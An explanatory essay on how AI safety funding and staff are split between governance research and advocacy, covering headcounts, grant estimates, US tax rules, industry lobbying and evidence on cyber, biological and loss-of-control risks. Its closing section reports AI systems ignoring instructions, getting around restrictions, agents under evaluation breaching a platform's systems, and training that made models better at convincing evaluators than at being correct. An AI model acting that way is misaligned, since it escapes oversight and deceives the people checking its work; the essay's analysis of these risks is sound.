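# Dividing resources between AI risk research and advocacy

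## What do research and advocacy mean here, and who disagrees about the balance?

The field of AI governance works on the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that shape how companies build and release artificial intelligence. It differs from technical safety work, which tries to make the models themselves behave as intended. Several hundred people now work in the field because they think advanced AI could cause severe harm, perhaps even human extinction, and many of them depend on philanthropic money. They have argued for years about how to spend it. Some want to fund more research on the risks and possible rules. Others think the main risks are already clear enough and want to fund advocacy to get rules adopted.

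Governance research is the study of AI risks and of the laws, standards and institutions that could reduce them. An essay from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, described the field as new and relatively neglected, and examined what arrangements would help people make decisions about AI well. A governance researcher might estimate how much AI will raise productivity, compare ways of testing models for dangerous abilities, or analyse how a proposed rule would work.

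Advocacy means arguing for a policy and trying to get decision-makers to adopt it. *AI safety advocacy*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, lists several kinds: meeting lawmakers or company staff, building coalitions with other groups, organising members of the public to call their representatives or boycott a product, and trying to shape public opinion. In 2025, child safety campaigners, artists, state officials and AI safety groups together defeated a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Other groups briefed the attorneys general of California and Delaware while OpenAI was trying to convert from a non-profit into a for-profit company.

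Direct lobbying is the part of advocacy that involves contacting legislators or officials to influence a specific law or rule. The distinction matters in the United States because tax law limits how much lobbying a 501(c)(3) organisation, whose donors can deduct their gifts, may do. A 501(c)(4) may lobby freely, but its donors get no deduction.

Plenty of work falls between research and advocacy. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an index that scores AI companies on their safety practices. Producing the scores takes research, but 80,000 Hours treats the index as a corporate campaign because its purpose is to pressure the companies.

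### A ladder of distance

In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a sequence of seven posts, Jason Green-Lowe (2025) argues for moving resources into advocacy. He directed the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington. His third post offers a way to sort these cases by ranking work according to how many steps separate it from a change in AI developers' incentives.

| Level | Kind of work | What it includes | Example |
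|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Government action | Passing and enforcing rules; sometimes the work of insurers, auditors and standards committees | A law that penalises reckless developers |
| 1 | Politics | Lobbying, litigation, open letters, press conferences, boycotts | A letter urging California's attorney general to block OpenAI's conversion |
| 2 | Drafting and its supports | Writing bills, treaties or standards; polling; legal surveys; research on opponents | A survey of AI rules already in force |
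| 3 | Commentary | Criticising, defending or first suggesting a proposal | A paper on how much computing power should bring a model under a rule |
| 4 | Theory | Forecasts, overviews, classifications | A catalogue of the risks and benefits of openly released models |

For example, compute monitoring is the idea that a government should track who uses very large amounts of computing hardware. Thinking of the idea, or explaining why it would be good policy, is level 3 work. Writing a bill to carry it out is level 2, showing the bill to a congressional office is level 1, and voting it into law is level 0. Green-Lowe argues that if nobody writes the bill, the idea won't become law, because politicians are too busy to turn an abstract idea into a statute.

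The levels measure distance rather than merit. Green-Lowe calls his level 4 examples, which include a 73-page RAND study of whether AI could cause human extinction, excellent academic research, but he complains that they don't set out what any particular official should do. When he wrote, he had few examples to put at level 0. California and New York have since passed laws that, according to 80,000 Hours, require the developers of the most advanced models to publish safety protocols, protect whistleblowers and report catastrophic incidents.

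The words "research" and "advocacy" are not much use at Level 2. Green-Lowe counts people by job title, so a policy analyst counts as a researcher even if she spends her days drafting bills for lobbyists to promote. He thinks perhaps 10% or 20% of the field should be doing that kind of drafting. A call to move people "from research to advocacy" can therefore mean either sending analysts to Washington or asking them to write about a bill instead of a concept.

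The ladder also takes for granted that people know roughly which way to push developers' incentives. That assumption is where the dispute began.

### How the dispute arose

In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy (a large funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving), wrote that people in the field did not know which "intermediate goals" were worth pursuing, meaning goals achievable now that would clearly raise the odds of a good outcome later. He had spent hundreds of hours on the question with experienced colleagues and found very little agreement, even on whether slower AI progress would be safer. His grants therefore tended to go to research that might clarify which goals to pursue, to training and career support, and to advocacy only for the few goals that looked clearly good. He was not especially hopeful about the research either, and doubted that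 previous attempts to provide strategic clarity, including his own, had made much progress.

In *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, MichaelA and MaxRa (2023) still called limited strategic clarity a key bottleneck for the field. In October and November 2022, they had asked 229 people they thought knowledgeable how they would feel about money going to 53 possible goals, and received 107 responses. Later in 2023, Muehlhauser published a list of policies that he tentatively thought would improve the odds of a good outcome, and remarked that much had changed since his earlier post.

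Technical researchers were meanwhile having a similar argument. In November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez published *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place. They guessed that about 80% of alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, were working directly on the technical problem, and thought the figure should be nearer 50%. They wanted the rest to try to delay dangerous systems and make AI companies more cautious, for example by holding conferences with company staff, building tests that might persuade a company to postpone a release, or writing papers that provided experimental evidence for abstract concerns. They barely discussed working with governments, where they said they had less experience. The most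 prominent reply, from a user named habryka, predicted that the world would get a lot worse if more people took the advice. He expected most of the outreach to be done badly by people who had not thought hard enough about AI.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had worked on alignment for many years, reported in its April 2024 newsletter that its new top priority was broad public communication and policy change. It had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier development for a very long time. One reader of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* wondered whether staff hired for their technical knowledge could manage such different work. MIRI had cut back on technical alignment but not on governance research. That December, in answer to a question from Effective Altruism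 Forum user Roko, a member of MIRI's communications team listed a new Technical Governance Team among its research programmes and mentioned that MIRI's 501(c)(3) status limited what it could do in Washington.

Green-Lowe's 2025 sequence shifted the argument to the balance between governance researchers and governance advocates. He counted about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in the United States and thought advocates should outnumber researchers. He partly blamed funders, writing that the big ones were staffed mostly by academic researchers who judged grants by informal procedures and did not see the value of political work. The result was a stock of "orphaned" policies, sound ideas that nobody had drafted properly or championed.

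The most recent round of the debate began in July 2026 with Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank, and draws on two years of meetings with European and international officials, whereas Green-Lowe writes mainly about Congress. By political will he means how far the people who set, enforce and report on policy have moved through four stages: hearing that serious people are worried, sharing the worry, pushing for safety, and pushing for it even at some personal sacrifice. He estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. He thinks the sceptics of 2022 were probably reasonable given the evidence they had, but that the evidence has since changed.

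### Where people stand now

People who want to shift resources to advocacy argue that decision-makers are under too little pressure. They say developers profit from releasing models early and bear little of the harm if something goes wrong, so more knowledge alone will not change what they do. Segerie argues that useful measures have already been proposed, but companies and governments are not carrying them out. He would like roughly one advocate per researcher, or even three. Green-Lowe grants that research was the right priority a decade ago, when the field was young, but thinks that job is largely done. He adds that researchers help mostly by making advocates more effective, which does little good while there are so few advocates.

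Segerie's position is narrower than his title suggests. He calls research the right choice for open questions, such as whether AI systems could have experiences (digital sentience). He objects to further study of risks that people already understand well enough to act on, and regards it as a form of avoidance. He also wants research on what persuades officials, how to turn political will into specific requirements, demonstrations of dangerous behaviour in models, and whether his own strategy is a mistake.

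Both men have an interest in the outcome. Segerie says so at the top of his essay and tells readers to discount his argument accordingly. Green-Lowe describes his first post as partly a fundraiser for the Center for AI Policy, which most institutional donors in AI safety had by then declined to support.

People who would put research first argue that nobody should campaign for a policy without good reason to think it will help. They think the obstacle Muehlhauser described in 2021 remains in some form: AI is changing quickly, experts disagree about basic matters, and a measure that looks prudent may turn out useless or harmful. One reader of Segerie's essay gave a current example. If future systems keep learning after their release, many of today's safety tests may stop measuring what matters, and a campaign to make those tests compulsory could do more harm than good. Those who favour research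 first may still support advocacy for the few policies they trust, as Muehlhauser did in his own grantmaking, but they want to identify more such policies before lobbying expands.

A third group would support both kinds of work but is selective about advocacy. 80,000 Hours, which advises on careers rather than grants, considers research important and advocacy often neglected, but warns that bad advocacy harms its own cause. Lawmakers and their staff have little time, and a single badly run meeting can damage other groups' access or credibility. 80,000 Hours recommends advocacy careers to people with the right temperament and some relevant experience, and suggests that others first spend a year in a legislative office, lobbying or communications. Larsen and colleagues similarly warned in their own proposal that many of the projects they had in mind would work only if people carried them out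 extremely well. People disagree about how skilled advocates need to be. When a commenter suggested that researchers below the top tier should move into advocacy if they met a minimum standard of skill, Segerie agreed and added that the standard is lower than people assume.

Finally, some people think that large-scale advocacy is too dangerous to encourage. In his 2022 reply to Larsen and colleagues, habryka argued that a community organised around political action would soon lose its ability to think clearly, because politics rewards exaggeration. He also expected talk of powerful AI to draw more people into building it, and vague public alarm to produce clumsy rules. He still listed buying time among the top candidates for what he should be doing himself, and thought that some fairly capable people ought to work harder at it, but the thought of 10,000 people trying it at once frightened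 him. Richard Ngo, whose objection Segerie reports, worries that raising the alarm without a concrete proposal channels energy into racing to build AI first, and he cites the founding of OpenAI as an example. Dean Ball takes the prospect of superintelligence fairly seriously but fears that advocates will succeed, because he expects hasty rules to bring lock-in, meaning that a policy becomes hard to change even after it proves mistaken. He also trusts the US government too little to want more than light regulation.

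## How are people and money divided today?

Green-Lowe counted AI governance staff at American organisations and arrived at 202.5 full-time equivalent (FTE) researchers and 55.75 FTE advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. One FTE is one person's full-time work, or the same hours spread over several people. He is confident that the true ratio, by his method, lies between 3 and 4.

### Counting the people

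He used the websites of the relevant organisations he knew of, with some help from LinkedIn, to sort people into two groups by job title. He put researchers, fellows and policy analysts in one group, and government relations associates, communications directors and engagement specialists in the other. He divided managers and support staff according to the work they supervised or supported. When a biography suggested that someone worked on AI governance only part of the time, he made what he calls a snap judgement and counted them as half a person. This took him a few hours.

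Green-Lowe has not published the list. Some of the organisations like to pass for general think tanks, and others want to avoid attacks from hostile senators. He thinks this discretion is a mistake, but he didn't want an argument about privacy to distract from the one about staffing, so he offers to show the list privately to people with a specific objection. Other outsiders have to trust the judgement of someone who was campaigning for more advocates, or repeat the work themselves, which is possible because he used only public information.

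Most of his exclusions work against his case. He left out the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI capabilities, because their main job is not governance. He left out British institutes whose work applies to American policy, and he knows of no comparable group of British advocates lobbying Washington. He also left out professors with no link to a policy institute, many of whom presumably do governance research and few of whom lobby. Finally, he excluded organisations that recruit and train people, and the training programmes mostly prepare people for research.

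Two of Green-Lowe's choices, however, raise the ratio of researchers to advocates. He omitted the ten people at his own organisation, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), because he expected them to lose their jobs soon. He also counted analysts who draft bills as researchers. If they made up a fifth of the "researchers", counting them with the advocates they support would lower the ratio to about 1.7. Job titles can also make the ratio too low, since a communications director may be counted as an advocate even if she spends most of her time publicising research papers.

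Some researchers also brief officials themselves. Green-Lowe supposes that researchers all give 10% of their time to advocacy, and that they achieve half as much per hour as professional advocates because they get less practice and have fewer contacts. That subtracts about 20 from the number of researchers and adds 10 to the number of advocates, leaving roughly 180 researchers and 65 advocates. He calls these assumptions generous, but he has no data on how researchers spend their time, and the result depends heavily on it, as the last row of this table shows.

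| Count | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Green-Lowe published it | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| With Epoch AI's 22 staff as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| With 64 researchers at three British institutes | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |
| With all ten CAIP staff as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Green-Lowe's adjustment for researchers who advocate | 180 | 65 | 2.8 |
| If researchers gave a quarter of their time, as effectively as professionals | 152 | 106 | 1.4 |

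Green-Lowe makes no matching adjustment for advocates who do research, such as the CAIP staff who wrote reports on whistleblowers and on competition with China. Researchers outnumber advocates in every version of the count, but the evidence doesn't firmly support a ratio of "three or four to one". All these figures cover only people who favour some kind of AI governance. Including people who want no AI regulation, such as the industry's lobbyists, would have given a very different answer for Washington as a whole.

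Less is known about the field outside the United States. Segerie estimates that there are about 45 non-technical organisations and 500 people worldwide, and that a fifth of them do advocacy. Green-Lowe's American ratio would imply the same share. Segerie guesses that perhaps five people in France meet policymakers and journalists about these risks. By comparison, the UN's climate convention had admitted 3,907 non-governmental organisations as observers by its 2025 conference.

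Training probably helps to maintain the current balance between research and advocacy. A former CAIP employee who published a post-mortem of the organisation in September 2025 counted more than ten fellowships that prepare people for AI safety research and none that lead directly into advocacy. Most existing advocates had more than ten years' experience. Advocacy jobs may also be scarce. A British lobbyist with five or six years' experience wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 that a search of six to twelve months had turned up one or two suitable vacancies.

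### Counting the money

The same post-mortem contains the best-known estimate of how the money is divided. Its writer looked through AI safety funders' public grant lists and found that less than 2% went to direct advocacy, roughly the work that 501(c)(4) organisations do. Allowing for unreported grants, the writer was 90% confident that the true share was between 1% and 15%. Someone familiar with the funding gave a best guess of 2.5%. The writer guessed that AI safety spending totalled about $800 million a year, so 2.5% would be $20 million.

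This estimate is very rough. The writer admits to not having fully run the calculation, and puts total spending between $400 million and $2 billion. At the extremes of both ranges, annual spending on direct advocacy could be as low as $4 million or as high as $300 million.

Unreported grants are a worse problem than the arithmetic. The listed grants would still give a fair idea of the proportions if funders left out the others at random, but some funders single out political advocacy as the kind of grant they may not disclose. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, leaves most of its grants off its public list. Private individuals, who face fewer legal obstacles to paying for lobbying, don't appear at all. A larger share of the unreported money than of the reported money probably goes to advocacy, but nobody outside the funders knows how much larger.

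Even the published records are easy to misread. In 2026 a donor searched Coefficient Giving's database for the word "policy" and identified only three of the 158 grants listed from its AI fund for 2025 as policy work. Another forum user quickly named five more policy grants of over $1 million each, including one to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, and one to Global Shield for advocacy on global catastrophic risks.

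The 2.5% estimate and Green-Lowe's count also measure different things. Advocates made up about 22% of the people he counted, but he looked only at governance. The money estimate includes technical safety research, which is expensive, in its denominator and leaves out advocacy by 501(c)(3) groups. The two estimates are still compatible. Dividing $20 million among 56 advocates gives around $360,000 each, which is high for a salary but believable if it also covers offices, events and support staff.

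### What US tax law allows

American tax law makes lobbying harder to fund than research. By default, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) judges whether lobbying is a "substantial part" of a 501(c)(3) charity's activities. It sets no fixed percentage and considers staff and volunteer time as well as money. A charity that lobbies too much in a single year may lose its tax exemption. If it does, it also owes a tax of 5% of that year's lobbying costs, and managers who knowingly approved the spending can owe another 5%.

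Most charities can choose a clearer test instead. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, it lets a charity spend on lobbying up to 20% of the first $500,000 of its budget for exempt purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million a year may therefore spend $250,000 on lobbying, while one that spends $50 million may spend $1 million, or 2%. A charity that exceeds the limit pays a 25% tax on the excess and may lose its exemption if it does so persistently over four years.

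The limits apply to attempts to influence legislation, so they allow other kinds of advocacy. MIRI, for example, has campaigned publicly as a 501(c)(3).

According to the IRS, a 501(c)(4) may lobby as its sole or primary activity, and may do some election work so long as that isn't its main business. The IRS's *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations* confirms that gifts to these groups aren't deductible as charitable contributions, which can cost donors a good deal. Under the federal rules for 2026, someone with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million in cash to a 501(c)(3) gets no deduction for the first $25,000 and saves 35% of the rest, or $341,250. The gift therefore costs the donor $658,750, and a 501(c)(4) would receive only that much at the same cost to the donor.

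Private foundations, which hold much philanthropic money, face tighter rules. The IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures* lists lobbying among the spending on which a foundation must pay tax. A foundation may give to a 501(c)(4), but it has to vet the recipient, get reports on how the money is spent and pass details to the government. According to the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)*, the recipient must also promise in writing not to use the grant to influence legislation. A foundation can therefore fund a 501(c)(4)'s research but not its lobbying.

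Foundations can partly get around this. Under the rule in the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a foundation may give unrestricted money to a 501(c)(3) public charity that lobbies a little, as long as it doesn't earmark the grant for lobbying. The charity may later spend some of the money on lobbying without making the foundation liable for tax, but the charity's own lobbying limits still apply.

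Many wealthy donors give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that let the donor recommend grants over time. These funds face similar restrictions. The statute (reproduced by OpenJurist) taxes their payments for non-charitable purposes, and many of their payments to organisations they have not vetted and monitored as a foundation would. In practice, many of these funds refuse to pay 501(c)(4)s at all, as do many company schemes that match employees' gifts. The CAIP post-mortem estimates that these barriers together make about 38% of American giving unavailable to 501(c)(4)s.

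The law explains only part of the imbalance. In August 2024 Coefficient Giving recommended $3 million for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a 501(c)(4). The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker more willing than most to support advocacy, has backed several 501(c)(4)s, among them CAIP, Encode and the action fund of the Center for AI Safety. The Long-Term Future Fund and Founders Pledge had no recorded grants to 501(c)(4)s as of September 2025. Some advocacy groups, such as Palisade, are 501(c)(3)s, which can easily take foundation money. A donor who follows the field closely reported in 2026 that most of these 501(c)(3) advocacy groups were short of funds too.

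### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

CAIP, a 501(c)(4), shut down in 2025 because it ran out of money. Unusually, it had asked Congress directly for a strict licensing system for advanced AI. Green-Lowe had blamed funders for neglecting political work. The post-mortem's writer at first mostly agreed, but several people who knew the funding world read a draft and said the problem was mostly CAIP itself.

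The writer came to agree that CAIP's own mistakes had mattered more than they had first believed. CAIP had hired too fast and put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and it lacked technical expertise. A reorganisation fixed only part of this. Staff also disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two founding members left early. The writer says they wouldn't blame a funder for counting that against CAIP.

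Funders also had more general worries. Congressional staff have little time for AI, so a weak group may use up meetings that a better one needs. A bad campaign could also lock in a flawed law or turn AI into a partisan issue. The post-mortem takes the second worry more seriously than the first. It accepts that this worry justifies demanding more of an advocacy group than of a research group, but argues that funders demand too much. It adds that funders employ four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts, and that their methods favour projects with quick, concrete results, which lobbying rarely produces.

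CAIP's closure alone can't show whether funders are biased against lobbying. A cautious but unbiased funder could reasonably have turned down an organisation that had lost two founders and reshuffled its staff. The post-mortem identifies no funder that rejected CAIP without at least a brief look, and other advocacy groups stayed open. But nobody the writer spoke to claimed that CAIP had done net harm, so less cautious funders might have kept it going while it learned. The closure is better evidence that few funders were prepared to support this kind of group than of their reasons.

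### How much the industry spends

Industry lobbying is much larger than the whole field. Eleven big technology companies spent over $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from AI-related issues in the first nine months of that year, and the consumer group Public Citizen found that more than one in four federal lobbyists was working on AI. OpenAI's spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $2.99 million in 2025. Nvidia, the chipmaker, spent $4.95 million, seven times as much as the year before. These figures exclude election spending, and Meta alone has planned to spend $65 million on state races in 2026.

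Campaigners often compare these sums with the $310,000 that the Center for AI Safety's action fund spent on lobbying in 2025. Eight technology companies together spent slightly more than that for every day Congress sat in the first half of the year. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the companies' totals include lobbying on matters unrelated to AI safety, while the $310,000 is one group's lobbying bill. The rough estimate of $20 million for the safety side covers the spending of whole organisations. If that estimate is roughly right, safety groups spent several times what OpenAI did on its own, but still far less than the industry did.

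Meetings with officials in Brussels are similarly unbalanced. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in the EU, counted 97 meetings on AI between senior European Commission officials and outsiders in 2023. Industry had 84, civil society 12 and academics one. Google alone had ten. "Civil society" here includes groups with all kinds of concerns about AI, so organisations worried about catastrophic risks had at most a fraction of the 12.

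### What changed in 2026

AI safety has far more money than it did when these estimates appeared, and much of it is going to research. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and building up the field. The funder expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone. As recently as March, its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) had warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically this year.

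The largest grants it names all went to research organisations: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research group; more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory; and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. It gives no separate figure for advocacy. Green-Lowe excluded technical researchers and Epoch from his ratio, so most of this money would not change it, but the grants lower advocacy's share of total AI safety spending.

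The same funder is also expanding its policy work. In July it put Caleb Watney, the co-founder of a Washington think tank, in charge of US AI policy and government relations, as Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced. A job advertisement, Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, says that new AI policy grantmakers will allocate tens of millions of dollars a year, sometimes substantially more, and mentions support for cross-party coalitions. A month earlier the funder hired a former climate communications grantmaker, who leads grants for strategic communications on AI governance, according to her profile, Coefficient Giving's *Samantha Wright*. If even a modest part of this new money reaches lobbyists and campaigners, it could match the entire $20 million estimate for 2025, though much of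 it may go to think tanks instead.

Research organisations are planning to grow in Washington as well. GovAI has six people on its American policy research team and hopes to have dozens, according to another job advertisement, *Head of US Policy*. It should have no trouble finding candidates, since GovAI says its fellowships attract nearly 20,000 applications a year for just over 100 places.

Some new money comes from AI developers and their staff. Anthropic has given $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that lobbies for safety legislation and also campaigns on child safety and jobs. That equals the post-mortem's rough estimate for a year of direct advocacy, though Anthropic has its own interest in how the law turns out. Anthropic's employees can also each give up to $5,000 a year to a political action committee, and many people expect them to donate much more once the company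 goes public. Coefficient Giving is planning for a wave of new philanthropy but says it doesn't know how much will arrive or when. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports that EA Funds, which pools donations and makes grants, has hired a full-time team for the new fund.

The 2025 figures are therefore out of date. Segerie still quoted 3.6 to 1 in July 2026, but he was repeating Green-Lowe's count, and both research and advocacy groups have hired since that count. Researchers probably still outnumber advocates in American AI governance, but the old count can't support such a precise ratio today. The money estimate is even more outdated, because Coefficient Giving's commitments alone now exceed the $800 million estimated for all funders combined. If direct advocacy funding has doubled to $40 million with Anthropic's gift, it would equal 4% of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion,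 and a smaller share once other funders' research spending is included. Funding for both research and advocacy could easily have grown while the proportion stayed the same.

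## Which AI risks are understood well enough to act on?

Segerie wants to move money out of research only for risks that people already understand well enough to act on, but he doesn't define that phrase. It could mean that people know how the harm would come about, that they have seen it happen, that they know how likely it is, or that they know a measure that would reduce it.

People can know how to prevent a harm without knowing what causes it or when it will happen. Naval surgeons knew that citrus fruit cured scurvy more than a century before anyone identified vitamin C. Geologists can explain earthquakes but can't say when the next one will strike, and engineers still know how to make buildings safer. Someone campaigning for a rule mainly needs evidence that it would work. The likelihood of the harm matters more as the rule gets more burdensome. A simple reporting requirement may be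 worth having against an unlikely danger, but it would be hard to justify halting AI development for years without some idea of the odds.

The table applies the four questions to three risks that come up often in this debate.

| Risk | Is the mechanism known? | Has anyone observed it? | Is the likelihood known? | Is there a measure known to reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted cyberattack | Yes | Yes, repeatedly | Attacks are certain, but AI's share of the damage is unclear | Several partial ones |
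| AI help with biological weapons | Mostly, though experts dispute how far advice can replace laboratory skill | Suspicious requests, but no publicly documented weapon | No | Several partial ones, many of them poorly tested |
| Loss of control over AI systems | In outline, from theory and small experiments | Early signs in laboratories and in one real breach, but nothing irreversible | No, and experts disagree widely | None that anyone has shown to work on much more capable systems |

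The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest review of the evidence. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report makes no policy recommendations and covers only evidence published before December 2025, so newer findings have made parts of it out of date.

### Cyberattacks

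AI-assisted cyberattacks come closest to passing all four parts of the test. The models that help programmers can also find weaknesses in software and write code to exploit them. In a contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, plus some that nobody had planted. Security researchers have also found experimental malware that requests new code from an AI service while it runs, to evade antivirus programs. This malware is vulnerable because the service can suspend the attacker's account.

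Real attackers use these tools too. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that someone had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion, with people making only the critical decisions. Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish, but this soon looked out of date. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The UN General Assembly set up this panel of 40 experts.

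The extra damage AI causes is much harder to estimate. Bengio and colleagues compared trends in several kinds of attack between 2024 and 2025 with evidence that attackers were using AI. They thought AI had very likely contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes. Attempts to steal login details rose by 23% and ransomware attacks on industrial organisations by 87%, but they judged that AI played a limited part in those increases, probably secondary to other causes. Better detection may also explain some of the rise in recorded attacks.

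No one knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more in the end. Both can use a tool that finds flaws, so a lot depends on who finds each flaw first.

The available remedies are useful but easy to get around. Developers block accounts linked to known attackers and use classifiers (programs that flag suspicious requests). An attacker can avoid both by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run offline. Tighter limits on what models will do could also hurt defenders, who need the same abilities to find and repair flaws. Defenders in critical sectors already adopt AI tools more slowly than attackers do, partly because there is no standard way to check the tools' quality.

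Advocates can therefore fairly claim that people understand this risk well enough to justify monitoring, incident reporting and better defences. The case for restricting access to capable models is weaker, because it depends on who benefits more from them.

### Biological weapons

In 2025 many people thought the biological risk was nearly as clear. General-purpose AI models can explain how to obtain and handle pathogens, and can help when a laboratory procedure goes wrong. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added safeguards to models they released that year because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

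Anthropic gathered some direct evidence on the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons by giving people up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining them. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) reports that those who used Claude 4 models without the usual protections scored higher and made fewer serious errors than those with only the internet. But writing a plan is much easier than growing a virus. According to a post from METR (2026), a group that tests AI capabilities, it was still unclear whether AI could help a novice do laboratory work otherwise beyond them.

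Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. All participants could use the internet, and a random half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received objectives but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

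The main measure was whether people completed three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference is small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

There were some signs that the models helped. People who had them succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%) and did so about six days sooner. They also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results after the trial, they estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups nevertheless rated YouTube as more helpful than any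 single model.

The trial was too small to settle the matter even for the models it used. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would succeed. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it tested novices rather than trained biologists, who are better able to spot a model's mistakes.

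The result is an even weaker guide to later models. Most of the models in the trial were available by June 2025, and GPT-5 arrived only in the trial's final weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a later analysis of the participants' conversations by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, found that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, and that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If bad advice held the novices back, a repeat of the trial might find a much larger effect, but better advice would help less if they mostly lacked hands-on skill. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, argues that the need for skill is a weak defence against misuse in any case, because the simplest route requires only basic laboratory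 techniques. Both analyses come from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, which produced the first jointly with the think tank RAND. Neither can replace a new trial, since advice can become more accurate without novices succeeding more often.

Results from computer-based tests are much more alarming. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The study appeared in the same month as the laboratory trial, and anyone who read only one of them would have a badly skewed idea of the risk. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices weren't making full use of the models' abilities.

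This is the best example of further study complicating a risk that many people considered settled. Before the results came out, biologists and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and each other's forecasts. The forecasters also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

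Actual attempts at misuse are harder to interpret. Enikos' Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis reports that in 2026 Anthropic stopped several scientists who were using its models for research that could contribute to biological weapons, and that some of the requests appear to have come from state laboratories. Such users already have the training that Hong's participants lacked. Anthropic describes the danger as unlikely but potentially very severe. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself.

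AI models designed for biology may be a bigger concern than chatbots. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the *New York Times* that chatbots' net effect on biological risk is still relatively limited, but that this could change as developers improve biological models. Researchers have already used models trained on genetic data to design working viruses that infect bacteria. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. Rules written for chatbots could fail to cover these tools.

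### Loss of control

People use the phrase "loss of control" for events of very different severity. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses it whenever humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Nobody has observed a permanent loss of control, but researchers and companies have seen systems ignore instructions and get around restrictions.

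Researchers understand in outline how an AI system could escape human control. The system would need the ability to escape, a tendency to use it against people's wishes, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. The tendency could come from ordinary mistakes in training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another, training on human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at answering correctly.

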